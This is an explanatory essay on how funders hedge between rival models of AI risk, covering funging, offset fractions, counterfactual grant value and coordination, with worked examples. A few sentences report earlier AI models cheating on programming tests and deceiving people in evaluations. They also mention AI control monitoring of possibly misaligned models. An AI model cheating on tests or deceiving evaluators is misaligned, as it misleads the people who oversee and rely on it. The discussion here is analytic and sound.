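# Funging and donor coordination when several funders hedge across rival models of AI risk

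## Rival models of AI risk and funders that split their budgets

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Philanthropy pays for much of the work done outside AI companies and governments. A funder here is any foundation, pooled fund or individual donor that gives this money, and a grantee is the organisation or researcher that receives it. The sums have grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

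Funders disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe, and many are unsure. Rival models of AI risk are incompatible accounts of how it could happen, and each favours different work. A funder that cannot tell which model is right may hedge by dividing its money so that it does acceptably well whichever is true. Other funders can see the division and move their own money in response, so that a gift to one area partly displaces theirs. Philanthropists call this effect funging, and it can undo the hedge, depending on how the other funders respond.

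A funder's credence in a model is its degree of belief in that model, expressed as a probability. A funder with a credence of 0.6 in a model would bet on it at odds of three to two.

Funders can't decide where to give from their credences alone, because grantees differ in how much more money they can use well, which is called their room for more funding or funding gap. For example, the founders of Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 to do large-scale alignment research, hoped to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if the early work went well. Coefficient Giving gave it $160 million, of which $108 million is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Room for more funding therefore depends partly on staff, and it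 changes as an organisation grows.

Each extra dollar usually starts to do less good than the one before (diminishing returns) well before an area runs out of room for more funding. In *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky roughly estimated that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in an area such as AI risk, and that beyond this point ten times the money would do about twice the good. For example, the $270 million after the first $30 million would do only as much good as that first $30 million, or one-ninth as much per dollar on average. Returns do not fall this fast everywhere (Karnofsky saw little decline in cash transfers to the global poor), and the point at which they fall can move. Coefficient Giving now spends far more on AI safety than the 2016 figure and reports that its own shortage of staff limits what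 it can achieve more than any shortage of good projects does.

### Four models of how AI could cause catastrophe

Most of the disagreement is about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it. The problem becomes acute with superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially everything.

On the bleakest model, alignment is very hard and today's methods will not solve it in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, holds this view. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that companies may soon build systems better than any human at any task, with little understanding of how they work and no robust way to steer them, and that human extinction is the likely default. MIRI therefore wants an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere and verify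 that none are running. It expects the world would then need to use that machinery for a long halt. This view mostly favours policy work, such as tracking advanced chips, restricting the publication of algorithms that make superintelligence cheaper to build, and drafting treaties that countries can enforce. In 2023 MIRI reordered its own priorities to favour policy. It continued some technical research but had become more pessimistic about that research succeeding in time if policy failed.

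A funder can share much of this worry and still prefer research to a halt. Resolution's founders think that experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to give anyone justified confidence before superintelligence arrives, and they want to get that confidence from theory. They are looking for, among other things, an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training procedure will reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution does not expect to prove such guarantees for neural networks either, but plans to prove them under stated assumptions about training and then make real training match those assumptions as closely as it can.

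In a more hopeful model, developers solve alignment by improving current methods step by step. In *Alignment is not solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that the problem, though unsolved, increasingly looks solvable. Leike also acknowledges bad signs, including earlier models that cheated on programming tests or deceived people in evaluations. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, described the current methods to Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026. Companies train a model towards a generally good character, build procedures in which models help supervise other models so that supervision keeps pace with ability, and closely monitor both the model's behaviour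 and its internal workings to catch bad behaviour and train it away.

Irving thinks this could work, but he is unsure whether good behaviour will generalise to situations unlike those in training. All the evidence so far comes from systems that are still below human level in important respects, and he expects a "phase shift" when they pass it. He told Reed about Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team trained it to write poetry as well, it stayed polite on factual questions but would write horrible poems about racism. One anecdote from about 2022 is weak evidence against the recent trend, and Irving himself grants that models generalise better as they improve. But the trend doesn't settle the question either, because nobody has yet observed a system past human level in those respects. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the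 research group Redwood Research, takes a position in between. He thinks the danger depends a good deal on how hard people try, and has written that political will and heavy investment in safety could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports.

Both of these models put the danger in the AI system's own goals. On another model, the main danger is what people do with AI. A terrorist might use it to design a pathogen, or a small group might use it to seize power. Alignment in the narrow sense doesn't protect against this, since a perfectly obedient system obeys whoever controls it. This model favours tests for dangerous capabilities, defences against biological and cyber attacks, security against the theft of models, and legal checks on whoever runs the most powerful ones. It can also turn a funder against work that the very-hard-alignment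 model recommends. MIRI accepts that any safe route through advanced AI probably gives fewer parties control over it. It considers the risk of lasting authoritarian rule fairly low if countries build the off switch together, and more severe if a halt comes after one country has gained a decisive lead. A funder who mainly fears a seizure of power might well want stronger assurances than that before paying for the off switch.

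In the last model, humans gradually lose influence without any attack or takeover, because the economy, and then politics, no longer depends on them. Irving raised a version of this with Reed while describing a future in which alignment succeeds. Once machines can produce and consume everything, market forces would not guarantee that people keep their resources or their political voice, so developers would also have to align AI to protect these. A funder who considers this the central danger would look to economics, law and the design of political institutions, and would see technical alignment as insufficient, even if necessary.

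More than one of these dangers could be real, and some projects address several. MIRI argues that its proposed off switch would reduce misuse and the risk of war as well. The models conflict about which danger is greatest, and this matters when a funder has to rank grants.

### Areas X and Y

Two research areas are enough to illustrate the problem of hedging. Area X is theoretical alignment research that seeks principled grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. Area Y is experimental research that improves the training, supervision and monitoring methods companies already use. A funder favours X if it believes alignment is very hard, and Y if it believes improving existing methods will be enough.

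Resolution is close to a pure example of X, although it plans experiments alongside its proofs. Redwood Research's work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned, is nearer to Y, because companies already plan to use this kind of monitoring. The pairing is also a simplification because people who think alignment is very hard may rank a halt above any research, including X, as MIRI's 2023 change of course shows. In the examples, though, a dollar spent on X does much more good than a dollar on Y if alignment is very hard, and much less if current methods can be improved.

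A single organisation can hedge between the two. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes a research programme meant to cover scenarios ranging from those in which safety is easy to those in which it is extremely difficult. The funder Coefficient Giving backs both sides. Besides the Resolution grant, its largest ever for AI safety, its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood.

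### Buckets

The same organisation's practice of dividing its budget between incompatible beliefs began with an earlier disagreement, unrelated to AI, about how much animals matter morally. In 2016 Karnofsky compared donating to the Against Malaria Foundation with funding campaigns to change corporate practice. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the foundation could save a year of human life for about $100, while the campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. A donor who values a hen's year as highly as a human's should therefore conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while one who thinks chickens do not matter morally should conclude that they do none.

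Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable moral and factual beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. He proposed "worldview diversification", which meant putting substantial, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview that Open Philanthropy found highly plausible. At that stage, the organisation set no fixed shares and funded each cause until returns fell off sharply or the money could clearly do more elsewhere.

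In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected to divide its capital into buckets, each a share of its budget reserved for whatever one worldview favours. It had concluded that judging every grant on one common scale would in effect put all its resources behind a single worldview. Under this approach, the funder sets each bucket's size partly according to its credence in the worldview. Each bucket then has its own standard for judging grants and for deciding whether to spend now or save, so a campaign for hens competes with other work for animals but not with malaria nets. Open Philanthropy expected at least half of its capital to go to buckets concerned with the long-term future, and about a tenth to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant following GiveWell's recommendations.

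The organisation has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money still comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that other donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion the organisation directed in 2025.

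Worldview diversification remains Coefficient Giving's policy. Its current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive one. These are much broader than models of AI risk. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard and someone who expects current methods to suffice can both hold the global catastrophic risk worldview, want the same outcome, and disagree only about how AI systems will behave. A model of AI risk is thus a purely empirical worldview, and evidence could in principle settle the dispute between rival models. Below the four worldviews, Coefficient Giving organises most of its AI teams by theme and describes them as hedging across different possible arrival dates for transformative AI. Giving rival models of AI risk separate buckets would apply the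 2018 device to a narrower disagreement than it was built for.

Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for smaller donors, or those with more conviction, to focus on a single area. Karnofsky went further in 2016, saying that diversification made no sense for an individual giving $100 a year, or even $100,000. Unlike a large funder, a small donor cannot exhaust the best opportunities in an area alone.

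Yet even a large funder seldom acts alone. The research group FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters. Resolution has one funder for now and intends to find more. Suppose that a funder with $100 million, equally unsure of both models, puts $50 million into X and $50 million into Y. Other funders had planned to give X $40 million, but they decide that X is now well supplied and send half of that to Y. The first funder's own money is still split evenly, but X has $70 million instead of the $90 million that funder expected. Progress on X depends on the field total, the amount all funders together spend on it, and the first funder controls only its own part.

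## Whether a hedge aims at one funder's spending or at the field's total

A funder that hedges may want to split its own money in certain proportions, or it may want the field's total spending to be split in certain proportions. These two aims lead to the same budget when the funder is the only one in the field, but they can lead to very different budgets when there are others.

Suppose that Funder A has $60 million, Funder B has $40 million, and they are the only funders of work in areas X and Y. A is equally unsure of both models and wants half of the field's money in X. B thinks it more likely that alignment is very hard and wants 80% in X. If A ignores B and splits its own money evenly, X gets $30 million from A, which is $50 million less than B wants there. B therefore gives its whole $40 million to X, which ends up with 70% of the field's money. To split the field's money evenly, A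 has to take account of B and give $10 million to X and $50 million to Y. B still gives everything to X, because X is still below 80%.

B's reaction makes the even split worse, but the split would be a problem even without it. If B had divided its own money 80/20 without considering A's spending, the field would have ended at 62/38, which A doesn't want either.

A's target follows from its credences if we assume that only the work favoured by the true model helps, and that progress in an area grows with the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling adds the same amount. A funder with credence *p* in the very-hard-alignment model then wants to maximise *p* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln *y*, where *x* and *y* are the totals that all funders spend on X and Y. The maximum comes when *x* is a share *p* of all the money, which is half for A, and 80% for B if its credence is 0.8. The formula uses field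 totals because a proof or an experiment is worth the same whoever paid for it. At 70/30, A should think that another dollar for Y does about 2.3 times as much good as another dollar for X (70 divided by 30), yet under the even split it has just put $30 million into X.

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, a guide from a career advice nonprofit, recommends a "portfolio approach" of this kind, in which people work out the best allocation for a whole community and then try to move the actual allocation towards it. The alternative is "single-player" thinking, which treats everyone else's choices as fixed. That assumption can be reasonable, for instance when other donors give out of emotional connection and won't change their giving in response. It would even have worked for A here, because B gives X $40 million in both cases. A's mistake was to leave B's money out of the calculation.

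How lopsided A's budget has to be depends on how large it is relative to B's. *Asset allocation and leverage for altruists with constraints* gives similar advice to people investing money they plan to give away. They should push the pool they share with other altruists towards its ideal portfolio, rather than hold that portfolio themselves. The essay models an investor who controls 1% of a pool that is mostly in global shares. With a cap on risk, this investor takes a short position in the stock market worth 76% of the portfolio, compared with 36% for someone who cares only about their own returns. An investor who controls much of the pool should hold something closer to the ideal portfolio for the whole pool. Similarly, if A had $90 million and B had $10 million, A would give $40 million to X and $50 million to Y, which is much closer to an even split.

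### The wish not to have backed the wrong model

Many people would still find A's 10/50 budget uncomfortable, because A will have spent most of its money on the wrong area if alignment turns out to be very hard. An investor would diversify against that risk, and Ozy and Scott (2014) debated whether donors should do the same in *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets*. Ozy argued that a society of careful donors would spread its money as investors do, in case some charities prove worthless. Scott replied that investors diversify largely because going broke is so much worse for them than growing rich is good, whereas the hundred-thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. If doctors now save 10,000 of the 100,000 people who catch a disease each year, it is worth accepting a one-third chance of saving none for a two-thirds chance of saving all of them.

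Scott's argument assumes that people should be risk-neutral, which not everyone accepts. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, show that an even split can be a mistake even for someone who is risk-averse about how the world turns out. They distinguish this from risk aversion about the difference one makes oneself. In their example, Mustafa has $1,000 to donate and thinks each of two health charities has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting the money lowers the chance that his gift achieves nothing from 50% to perhaps 25%. But $1,000 barely changes the risks that the world faces, so the split mostly reduces the risk that he himself makes no difference.

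Another of their cases, described with a coin toss, closely matches A's position. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be very hard or not, and other funders' spending on X will achieve 10 units of good if it is very hard and nothing if it isn't. A new funder could split its money and add 10 units either way, which leaves the world with 20 units if alignment is very hard and 10 if it isn't. Or it could put everything into Y, adding nothing if alignment is very hard and slightly more than 20 units if it isn't, which leaves the world with 10 or slightly more than 20. Both plans give the world an even chance of 10 units or a higher total, and the higher total is slightly larger under the second plan. A funder that dislikes risk in its own contribution will still choose the first plan if that difference is small enough.

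Two cautious funders can also do worse together than two bold ones. Greaves and colleagues imagine Rio and Renzo, who can each save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves either four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. If both play safe, they save four lives and cause two small harms. If both gamble, they save four lives for certain and cause no harm. Rival models of AI risk link X and Y in much the same way if exactly one of the models is true. A funder that backs only X and another that backs only Y hedge the field between them, and neither has to pay for staff who can judge both areas. If both choose X, the field has no hedge.

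Greaves and colleagues say that caring about one's own record can't come from pure benevolence. They don't call it wrong, and they leave open that a donor might have other reasons for it, such as wanting a meaningful life.

### Which reasons for diversifying depend on other funders

Large funders mostly don't justify hedging by an investor's fear of loss. Coefficient Giving accepts that philanthropy has no equivalent of going bankrupt and gives other reasons for spreading its money.

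Diminishing returns is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Karnofsky imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, at a scale where ten times the money does twice the good. Suppose one share of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview. Putting all ten shares into the best worldview does 10 units (five times two), while giving one share to each does 14 (five plus nine). Karnofsky adds that the case for spreading fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. The calculation also assumes that no one else is funding these worldviews. Returns in an area fall as its total funding grows, so a funder has to count what others have already given. If other funders withdraw a dollar for each dollar it adds, the total doesn't change and the funder gains nothing by spreading.

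Coefficient Giving finds another reason most compelling, which is that some worldviews share no scale on which to compare them. Karnofsky approached this by asking what people with different values would agree to before they knew how much money each would have. They might agree that whoever ended up far richer than the rest should spend something on everyone's causes. By the earlier estimate, a tenfold cut to the rich person's favourite cause would only halve the good that person could have done, and the others would gain a great deal. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets together and promise to split any winnings.

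Other funders can defeat the purpose of a promise like that, even though it concerns one's own money. A friend who cares about hens wants fewer hens in cages, and gains nothing from the deal if other donors leave when the winner starts giving. Karnofsky suggested that the agreement might favour neglected causes, and judging neglect already means looking at the field's total. The argument has little force for rival models of AI risk, which differ over facts, but it might apply where they also differ over values, such as how bad lasting authoritarian rule would be compared with extinction.

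Learning and staff capacity are different because they belong to the funder. If A makes grants in X and B withdraws the same amount, A's staff have still learned to judge work on X, and A can expand there quickly if its credences change. But this takes only a modest presence. In 2016 Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with one to three others who knew it well enough to give feedback, and rapidly diminishing returns to more staff. Funders can also share knowledge. 80,000 Hours points out that donors who each know a different charity well can swap information and both choose better.

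Hedging can also benefit a funder's reputation and morale, and these benefits remain even if other funders change their spending in response. Karnofsky thought that a broad set of causes helped casual observers understand the organisation's motives and made it a more interesting place to work, although he wouldn't have diversified for morale alone. Observers and job applicants look at the grants a funder makes, and few will work out how other funders responded. For a hedge between X and Y, these benefits are probably small, since theoretical and experimental alignment research look like the same cause to most outsiders.

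Diminishing returns is therefore the only one of these reasons that can determine how much a funder should spend on each of two rival models, and it concerns field totals. The reasons that don't depend on other funders support keeping some spending in each area. In the original example, A's $10 million for X already gives it plenty of contact with that work. If B also had $60 million and put it all into X, A would have to give X nothing to balance the field. A might still spend a few million dollars on X to keep up its knowledge of the area, and accept a slightly unbalanced field.

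### Small donors

A donor who cares only about totals, and gives too little to change them much, shouldn't split their donations. *Giving your all*, by the economist Steven Landsburg (1997), argues this using the example of a donor who plans to give to CARE, an aid charity, and then to the American Cancer Society. If this donor learned that a stranger had given CARE $100, they wouldn't switch to the cancer charity. The donor's own $100 does CARE no more good than the stranger's, so giving it is no reason to switch either.

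*The one charity theorem* starts from the fact that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range, so a small gift barely changes how much good the next dollar would do at each charity. The total good is then close to the sum of each gift multiplied by a fixed value per dollar, and the donor does the most good by giving everything to the charity with the highest value per dollar. Suppose a donor with $10,000 is exactly as unsure as A, and the field is spending $70 million on X and $30 million on Y. Another dollar does 2.3 times as much good in Y, and still does after the donor has given Y the full $10,000. The donor's uncertainty doesn't change this, because the calculation already includes the credence of one half.

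The theorem doesn't apply when a recipient needs a known sum to reach a threshold, or when it is so small that even a modest gift uses up its best opportunities, as could happen with a two-person research group. Otherwise its conclusion is hard to avoid. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, agrees that the most persuasive reasons for splitting donations apply to large grantmakers and not to typical individuals.

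Reaching a target division across the field gets harder when many small donors think alike. One participant in *Dialogue on donation splitting* imagines 1,000 people with $1,000 each, who all think that charity A is slightly better than charity B at present and that the best final division is $700,000 to A and $300,000 to B. If they each back the current favourite without seeing the others' donations, A gets the whole million. They could reach the best division by each giving $700 to A and $300 to B, or by giving one after another while watching a running total. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* relies on the second method, in which people give to the best charity until it has no room for more funding and the next donors move on to another.

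The two participants moved closer together. One first saw the similarity of donors' choices as a medium-to-large problem but came to call it small-to-medium. The other had doubted the case for splitting but came to find it quite plausible that donors should split more than they do. A commenter added that donors don't all give at once, since large funders can wait until February, ask charities what they received over the winter, and fill the gaps. Splitting is thus a reasonable policy for donors who can't see each other's gifts, but its purpose is still to get the field's total right.

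### Whether a funder can see the totals

One objection to aiming at field totals is that nobody knows them. Funders announce grants late or not at all, and someone has to decide whether a project counts as X or Y, which is hard for a mixed programme like Resolution's. Scott conceded that donors who knew nothing about one another's giving should give in the proportions they hoped everyone else would use. But he and Ozy were writing about ordinary charities, whose approximate budgets Scott thought anyone could look up.

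A rough estimate of B's giving may be good enough. In the earlier example, A wants X to receive $50 million in total and has to guess what B will give. If A guesses correctly, the field balances. If A guesses $30 million and B gives $40 million, A puts $20 million into X and the field ends at 60/40, which is still better than the 70/30 that A would get by ignoring B. In general, the total for X is off by the size of A's error, whereas if A ignores B, it is off by the difference between B's contribution to X and an even $20 million. A rough estimate helps whenever the error is smaller than that difference. A funder can therefore use public grant databases, though they are incomplete, when the field leans heavily one way, but they are of little use for correcting a tilt of a few per cent. They also cover only past grants, and B may change its plans once it sees what A has done.

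## Funging and the counterfactual value of a grant

In the examples so far, B gave X $40 million whichever budget A chose, but funders often adjust to each other's grants. Funging happens when one funder gives less to something because another funder gave more, so that the money ends up elsewhere. The word comes from "fungible", meaning interchangeable. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) compares it to a wedding registry. If one guest buys the couple a toaster, another guest who had planned to buy it can spend the money on something else.

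The offset fraction, *f*, is the share of a donated dollar that other funders withdraw from the same recipient in response. In the earlier example, a funder gave X $50 million, and other funders cut their own giving to X from $40 million to $20 million. *f* was therefore 20/50, or 0.4, and each dollar of the gift raised X's total by only 60 cents. *f* is 0 when other funders withdraw nothing and 1 when they withdraw as much as was given, which leaves the recipient with what it would have had without the gift.

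The offset fraction can also be negative, when a gift leads others to give more to the same recipient. This is called crowding in, or leverage in GiveWell's terms. On the registry, guests who buy six of the twelve place settings may prompt another guest to buy the rest so that the couple have a full set.

With an *f* of 1, a donor can end up funding a charity they never chose. Suppose GiveWell has $15 million to direct and knows of two excellent opportunities. Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A programme, the better of the two, needs $5 million, and the Against Malaria Foundation needs $20 million for malaria nets. GiveWell would fully fund the vitamin programme and put the remaining $10 million into nets. If a donor gives $50 to the vitamin programme, GiveWell can give it $50 less, and the nets get $50 more. GiveWell uses this example to explain why it reports what its grants achieve rather than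 trying to say what each donation achieves.

### Effects that resemble funging

A grantee can also move money between its own projects. A funder might give a research group $1 million for experiments that the group had already planned to pay for from its general funds. The group can then spend those general funds on theory. Restricting the grant to experiments has then achieved little, but *f* is 0 because the group still has an extra $1 million and no other funder has withdrawn anything.

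Economists mostly use "crowding out" for public spending that reduces private spending. A government may borrow so much that interest rates rise and firms invest less, or its grant to a theatre may lead private donors to give the theatre less. The second case overlaps with funging, and GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) uses "crowd out" to define funging. A study of crowding out may measure only how far private giving fell, but a funder deciding on a grant also needs to know what the donors did with the money they would otherwise have given.

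A foundation that offers to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar is promising an *f* of −1, but it may have meant to give the money anyway. GiveWell (2011) warned that the more leverage a donor claims to have, the more likely it is that somebody else is leveraging the donor. When another funder covers a major part of the costs, the donor should ask whether that funder would have covered all of them. If so, the donor's dollar saves that funder a dollar, and *f* is actually 1.

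Funders also hold back when a project has no good use for more money, and this does the project no harm. In *Giving Multipliers*, a report for the donor-advising charity Founders Pledge, Flynn-Do (2022) imagines a charity that can use $100 well and a benefactor who will fill whatever gap remains. When another donor gives $50, the benefactor gives $50 instead of $100, so the donor has in effect paid for whatever the benefactor does with the $50 saved. The charity loses nothing, because it had no good use for $150. If it could have used the full $150, the loss would have been real. Flynn-Do points out that badly informed or unresponsive funders sometimes do the opposite and keep giving to a project that already has more than it can use.

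### What a donated dollar is worth

The counterfactual value of a grant is the difference between what happens if the funder makes it and what would have happened otherwise. It depends on how much other funders withdraw and on what they buy with the freed money:

value of a dollar = (1 − *f*) × value at the target + *f* × value of what the other funder buys with the freed dollar

The donor judges both values by its own worldview. The other funder may think its next purchase is excellent, but the donor counts only the good it expects that purchase to do.

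Suppose that a dollar at the target does 10 units of good and that *f* is 0.8. The target gains 20 cents, which does 2 units. If the donor thinks a freed dollar does 6 units, the other 80 cents does 4.8, and the donated dollar is worth 6.8 units in all. If the freed money does nothing, the donated dollar is worth 2. If the donor thinks the freed money does harm, at −2 units per dollar, the donated dollar is worth 0.4.

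The donor might have an alternative worth 7 units per dollar that no other funder would react to. Each dollar that moves from the target to the other funder's purchase reduces the grant's value by 10 − *v* units, where *v* is the value of a freed dollar. The grant starts with a 3-unit advantage per dollar, so it beats the alternative only if *f* is below the break-even offset fraction of 3 / (10 − *v*).

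| Value of a freed dollar | Value of a donated dollar when *f* = 0.8 | Break-even *f* against an alternative worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.8 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Other funders may also offset a grant to the alternative, so the donor has to do the same calculation for it. If they would withdraw 80 cents per dollar there too and waste it, the alternative's value falls from 7 to 1.4, and the original target is ahead again at 2.

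For an all-or-nothing grant, *f* is the probability that another funder would have paid. GiveWell estimates such probabilities for seasonal malaria chemoprevention, which gives children preventive drugs. If GiveWell doesn't pay, it thinks there is a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would do so in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo. It also estimates that the Global Fund, one of those two funders, would otherwise do about 14% as much good with its money as the chemoprevention would. With these figures, the formula implies that a dollar keeps about 83% of its value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo.

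GiveWell's final estimate was that the programme does about 30 times as much good per dollar in Sokoto as giving people cash, and 11 times as much in Togo. Without funging, the estimates would rise to roughly 36 and 25, so funging explains much but not all of the gap between the two places. Togo still cleared GiveWell's general bar of 10 times cash, so a 65% chance that someone else would pay did not rule out a grant there.

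When a reader asked GiveWell whether it had evidence for probabilities like 20% and 65%, a staff member, Chandler Brotak, replied that they were necessarily subjective guesses. GiveWell has occasionally checked such guesses by looking at whether programmes it turned down found money elsewhere. It gives a single best guess because it has to make a decision, and publishes a range alongside it.

The same formula covers crowding in. In GiveWell's 2018 example, a charity spends $5,000 on magic pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250 lives. GiveWell once counted everyone's costs equally, which gives $10 per life. It later halved the government's costs because the government's other option was half as effective, which gives $7.50. Its newer method counts only the charity's $5,000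 and subtracts the 250 lives, which gives about $6.67. In the formula, *f* is −1. Each donated dollar puts two dollars into a programme that saves a life for every $10 and takes one dollar from a programme that saves a life for every $20. The gain is 0.15 lives per dollar, or one life for $6.67.

### Why disagreement makes funging more costly

Funging does little harm when funders agree. Flynn-Do models a community of funders who share the same information, estimate the value of every opportunity the same way, and fund the best ones first. The "community bar" is the value of the best opportunity they haven't yet funded. If an outsider funds anything above the bar, the community moves its own money to the opportunity at the bar, so the outsider's gift is worth exactly as much as a gift to that opportunity.

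Suppose the bar is at 6 units per dollar. A gift to a project worth 10 units per dollar then has a counterfactual value of 6, the same as a gift made directly at the bar. The outsider gets this same value from any project above the bar, unless they find one that the community has missed. A donor who knows less than the large funders might even welcome this.

As Flynn-Do acknowledges, real funders disagree about cost-effectiveness and don't all see the same opportunities, so there is no true community bar. A project only has to appeal to one funder. A funder that withdraws from a project moves its money to the next item on its own list, which may be near the bottom of the donor's list.

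Rival models of AI risk can produce lists that differ in this way. Suppose A is now fairly sure that developers can make AI safe by improving current methods, and B is fairly sure that alignment is very hard. Both value a programme that trains new alignment researchers. The programme is a shared priority, meaning work that several funders value even though they disagree about other work. A thinks a dollar does 10 units of good in the training programme, 7 in experimental research (Y) and 1 in theoretical research (X). B also thinks it does 10 in the programme, but 1 in Y and 7 in X.

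If A gives a dollar to the training programme and B moves 80 cents from it to X, A's dollar is worth 2.8 units by A's estimate. A would do better to give the dollar to Y, even though A ranks the programme first, provided B doesn't change its own grants in response. If B had shared A's model, the 80 cents would have gone to Y, and A's dollar would have been worth 7.6 units. B offsets the same fraction in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from where B moves the money.

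If the donor thinks the freed money will do harm, the last term of the formula is negative. For example, a funder who mainly fears a seizure of power might consider money for MIRI's off switch harmful.

Funging reduces the value of a grant less when the funder is unsure which model is right. At the earlier 70/30 split, when A was equally unsure of both models, it valued another dollar for Y 2.3 times as much as one for X. Suppose A gives Y a dollar worth 10 units, and other funders withdraw 80 cents of it and spend that on X. The freed money is worth about 4.3 units per dollar to A, so A's dollar is worth about 5.4 units. A funder certain that current methods will suffice would value the freed money at nothing and its own dollar at 2 units.

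A confident funder should also be slow to conclude that another funder's favourite work is worthless. 80,000 Hours argues that when others in a community rate an option much higher than you do, that is some evidence you have underrated it. The funder should take this evidence into account when estimating the value of the freed money. Doing so can bring two funders' priorities closer together, but funders who have already heard each other's arguments may still disagree a great deal.

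### Asking who else would pay

Funders often respond to the risk of funging by declining applications that someone else would pay for, a practice called counterfactual grantmaking. Parfit (1984) gives a simple example in its favour in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose I can save either J's life or K's arm. Somebody else will certainly save J if I don't, but nobody else can save K's arm. Although a life matters more than an arm, I should save the arm, because J will live either way.

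In Parfit's case the other rescuer has nothing else to do. Another funder usually has other uses for its money, so a donor that asks only whether the project would have gone ahead anyway leaves out the last term of the formula. 80,000 Hours describes the same mistake among people choosing jobs. In its example, Amy turns down a good job because Bob would otherwise take it, forgetting that her taking it would free Bob to do something else. If Bob shares her aims, his next-best option is probably quite valuable to her.

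Suppose another funder is certain to pay for a project if A doesn't, and A values that funder's next purchase at 6 units per dollar. A should pay for the project if its own best alternative is worth 5 units per dollar, but decline if the alternative is worth 7. The other funder is equally willing to pay in both cases, so A can't decide on that basis alone. If the two funders mostly agree, it will hardly matter which of them pays. Declining is more often right when they hold rival models, because A then values the other funder's purchases less.

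80,000 Hours allows a donor to ignore freed money if the other donor isn't aligned and would do something of low impact with it. This shortcut is reasonable when the other donor's use of the money has about zero value, but it overstates the grant's value when that use does harm. In the table's last row, a donor who ignored the freed money would value the grant at 2 instead of 0.4.

Waiting for other donors also takes up the grantee's time. If a research institute has a $100,000 funding gap, other donors will probably fill it eventually, but its leaders have to keep fundraising until then. A donor who fills the gap early saves them that time, as 80,000 Hours points out, and frees the other donors' money.

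Counterfactual grantmaking also depends on the other funder not doing the same. *Philanthropic coordination* describes how two donors who share a favourite charity may each leave it to the other, so that neither funds it. A funder that declines whenever someone else would pay also causes funging, since anyone who gives to a project that this funder would have supported displaces its money.

### How two funders can claim too much or too little

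When funders use counterfactual value to claim credit, their claims can add up to more or less than the good a project did. Suppose a project costs $1 million and does 100 units of good, and A and B each pay half. If either would have paid for all of it without the other, the project didn't depend on either of them, so each seems to have achieved nothing, although their money paid for it. If instead neither could have paid more than half, the project depended on both. Each can then claim all 100 units, and their claims add up to 200.

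Counting freed money resolves part of the first puzzle. A's $500,000 left B with $500,000 to spend on something else, and A achieved whatever that spending did. In the second case, both funders can be responsible for the whole without contradiction. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* compares this to a debate in which two of three judges vote for the winner. The result depended on each of those two votes and on the winner's own performance, so three people are each responsible for all of it.

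These claims become a problem when donors pay for each one separately. In an example from 80,000 Hours, GiveWell does research and another charity, The Life You Can Save, promotes it. Together they raise $10 that neither could have raised alone. Each asks its donors for $6 in running costs and truthfully says that the $10 wouldn't have been raised without it. Each charity looks like a good investment, but the donors have spent $12 in total to raise $10.

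Whether donors overpay depends on what people have already decided. If GiveWell has finished the research and would have done it anyway, its $6 is already spent, and a donor can sensibly pay The Life You Can Save up to $10 to promote it. Donors overpay when they are still deciding whether to fund both the research and the promotion.

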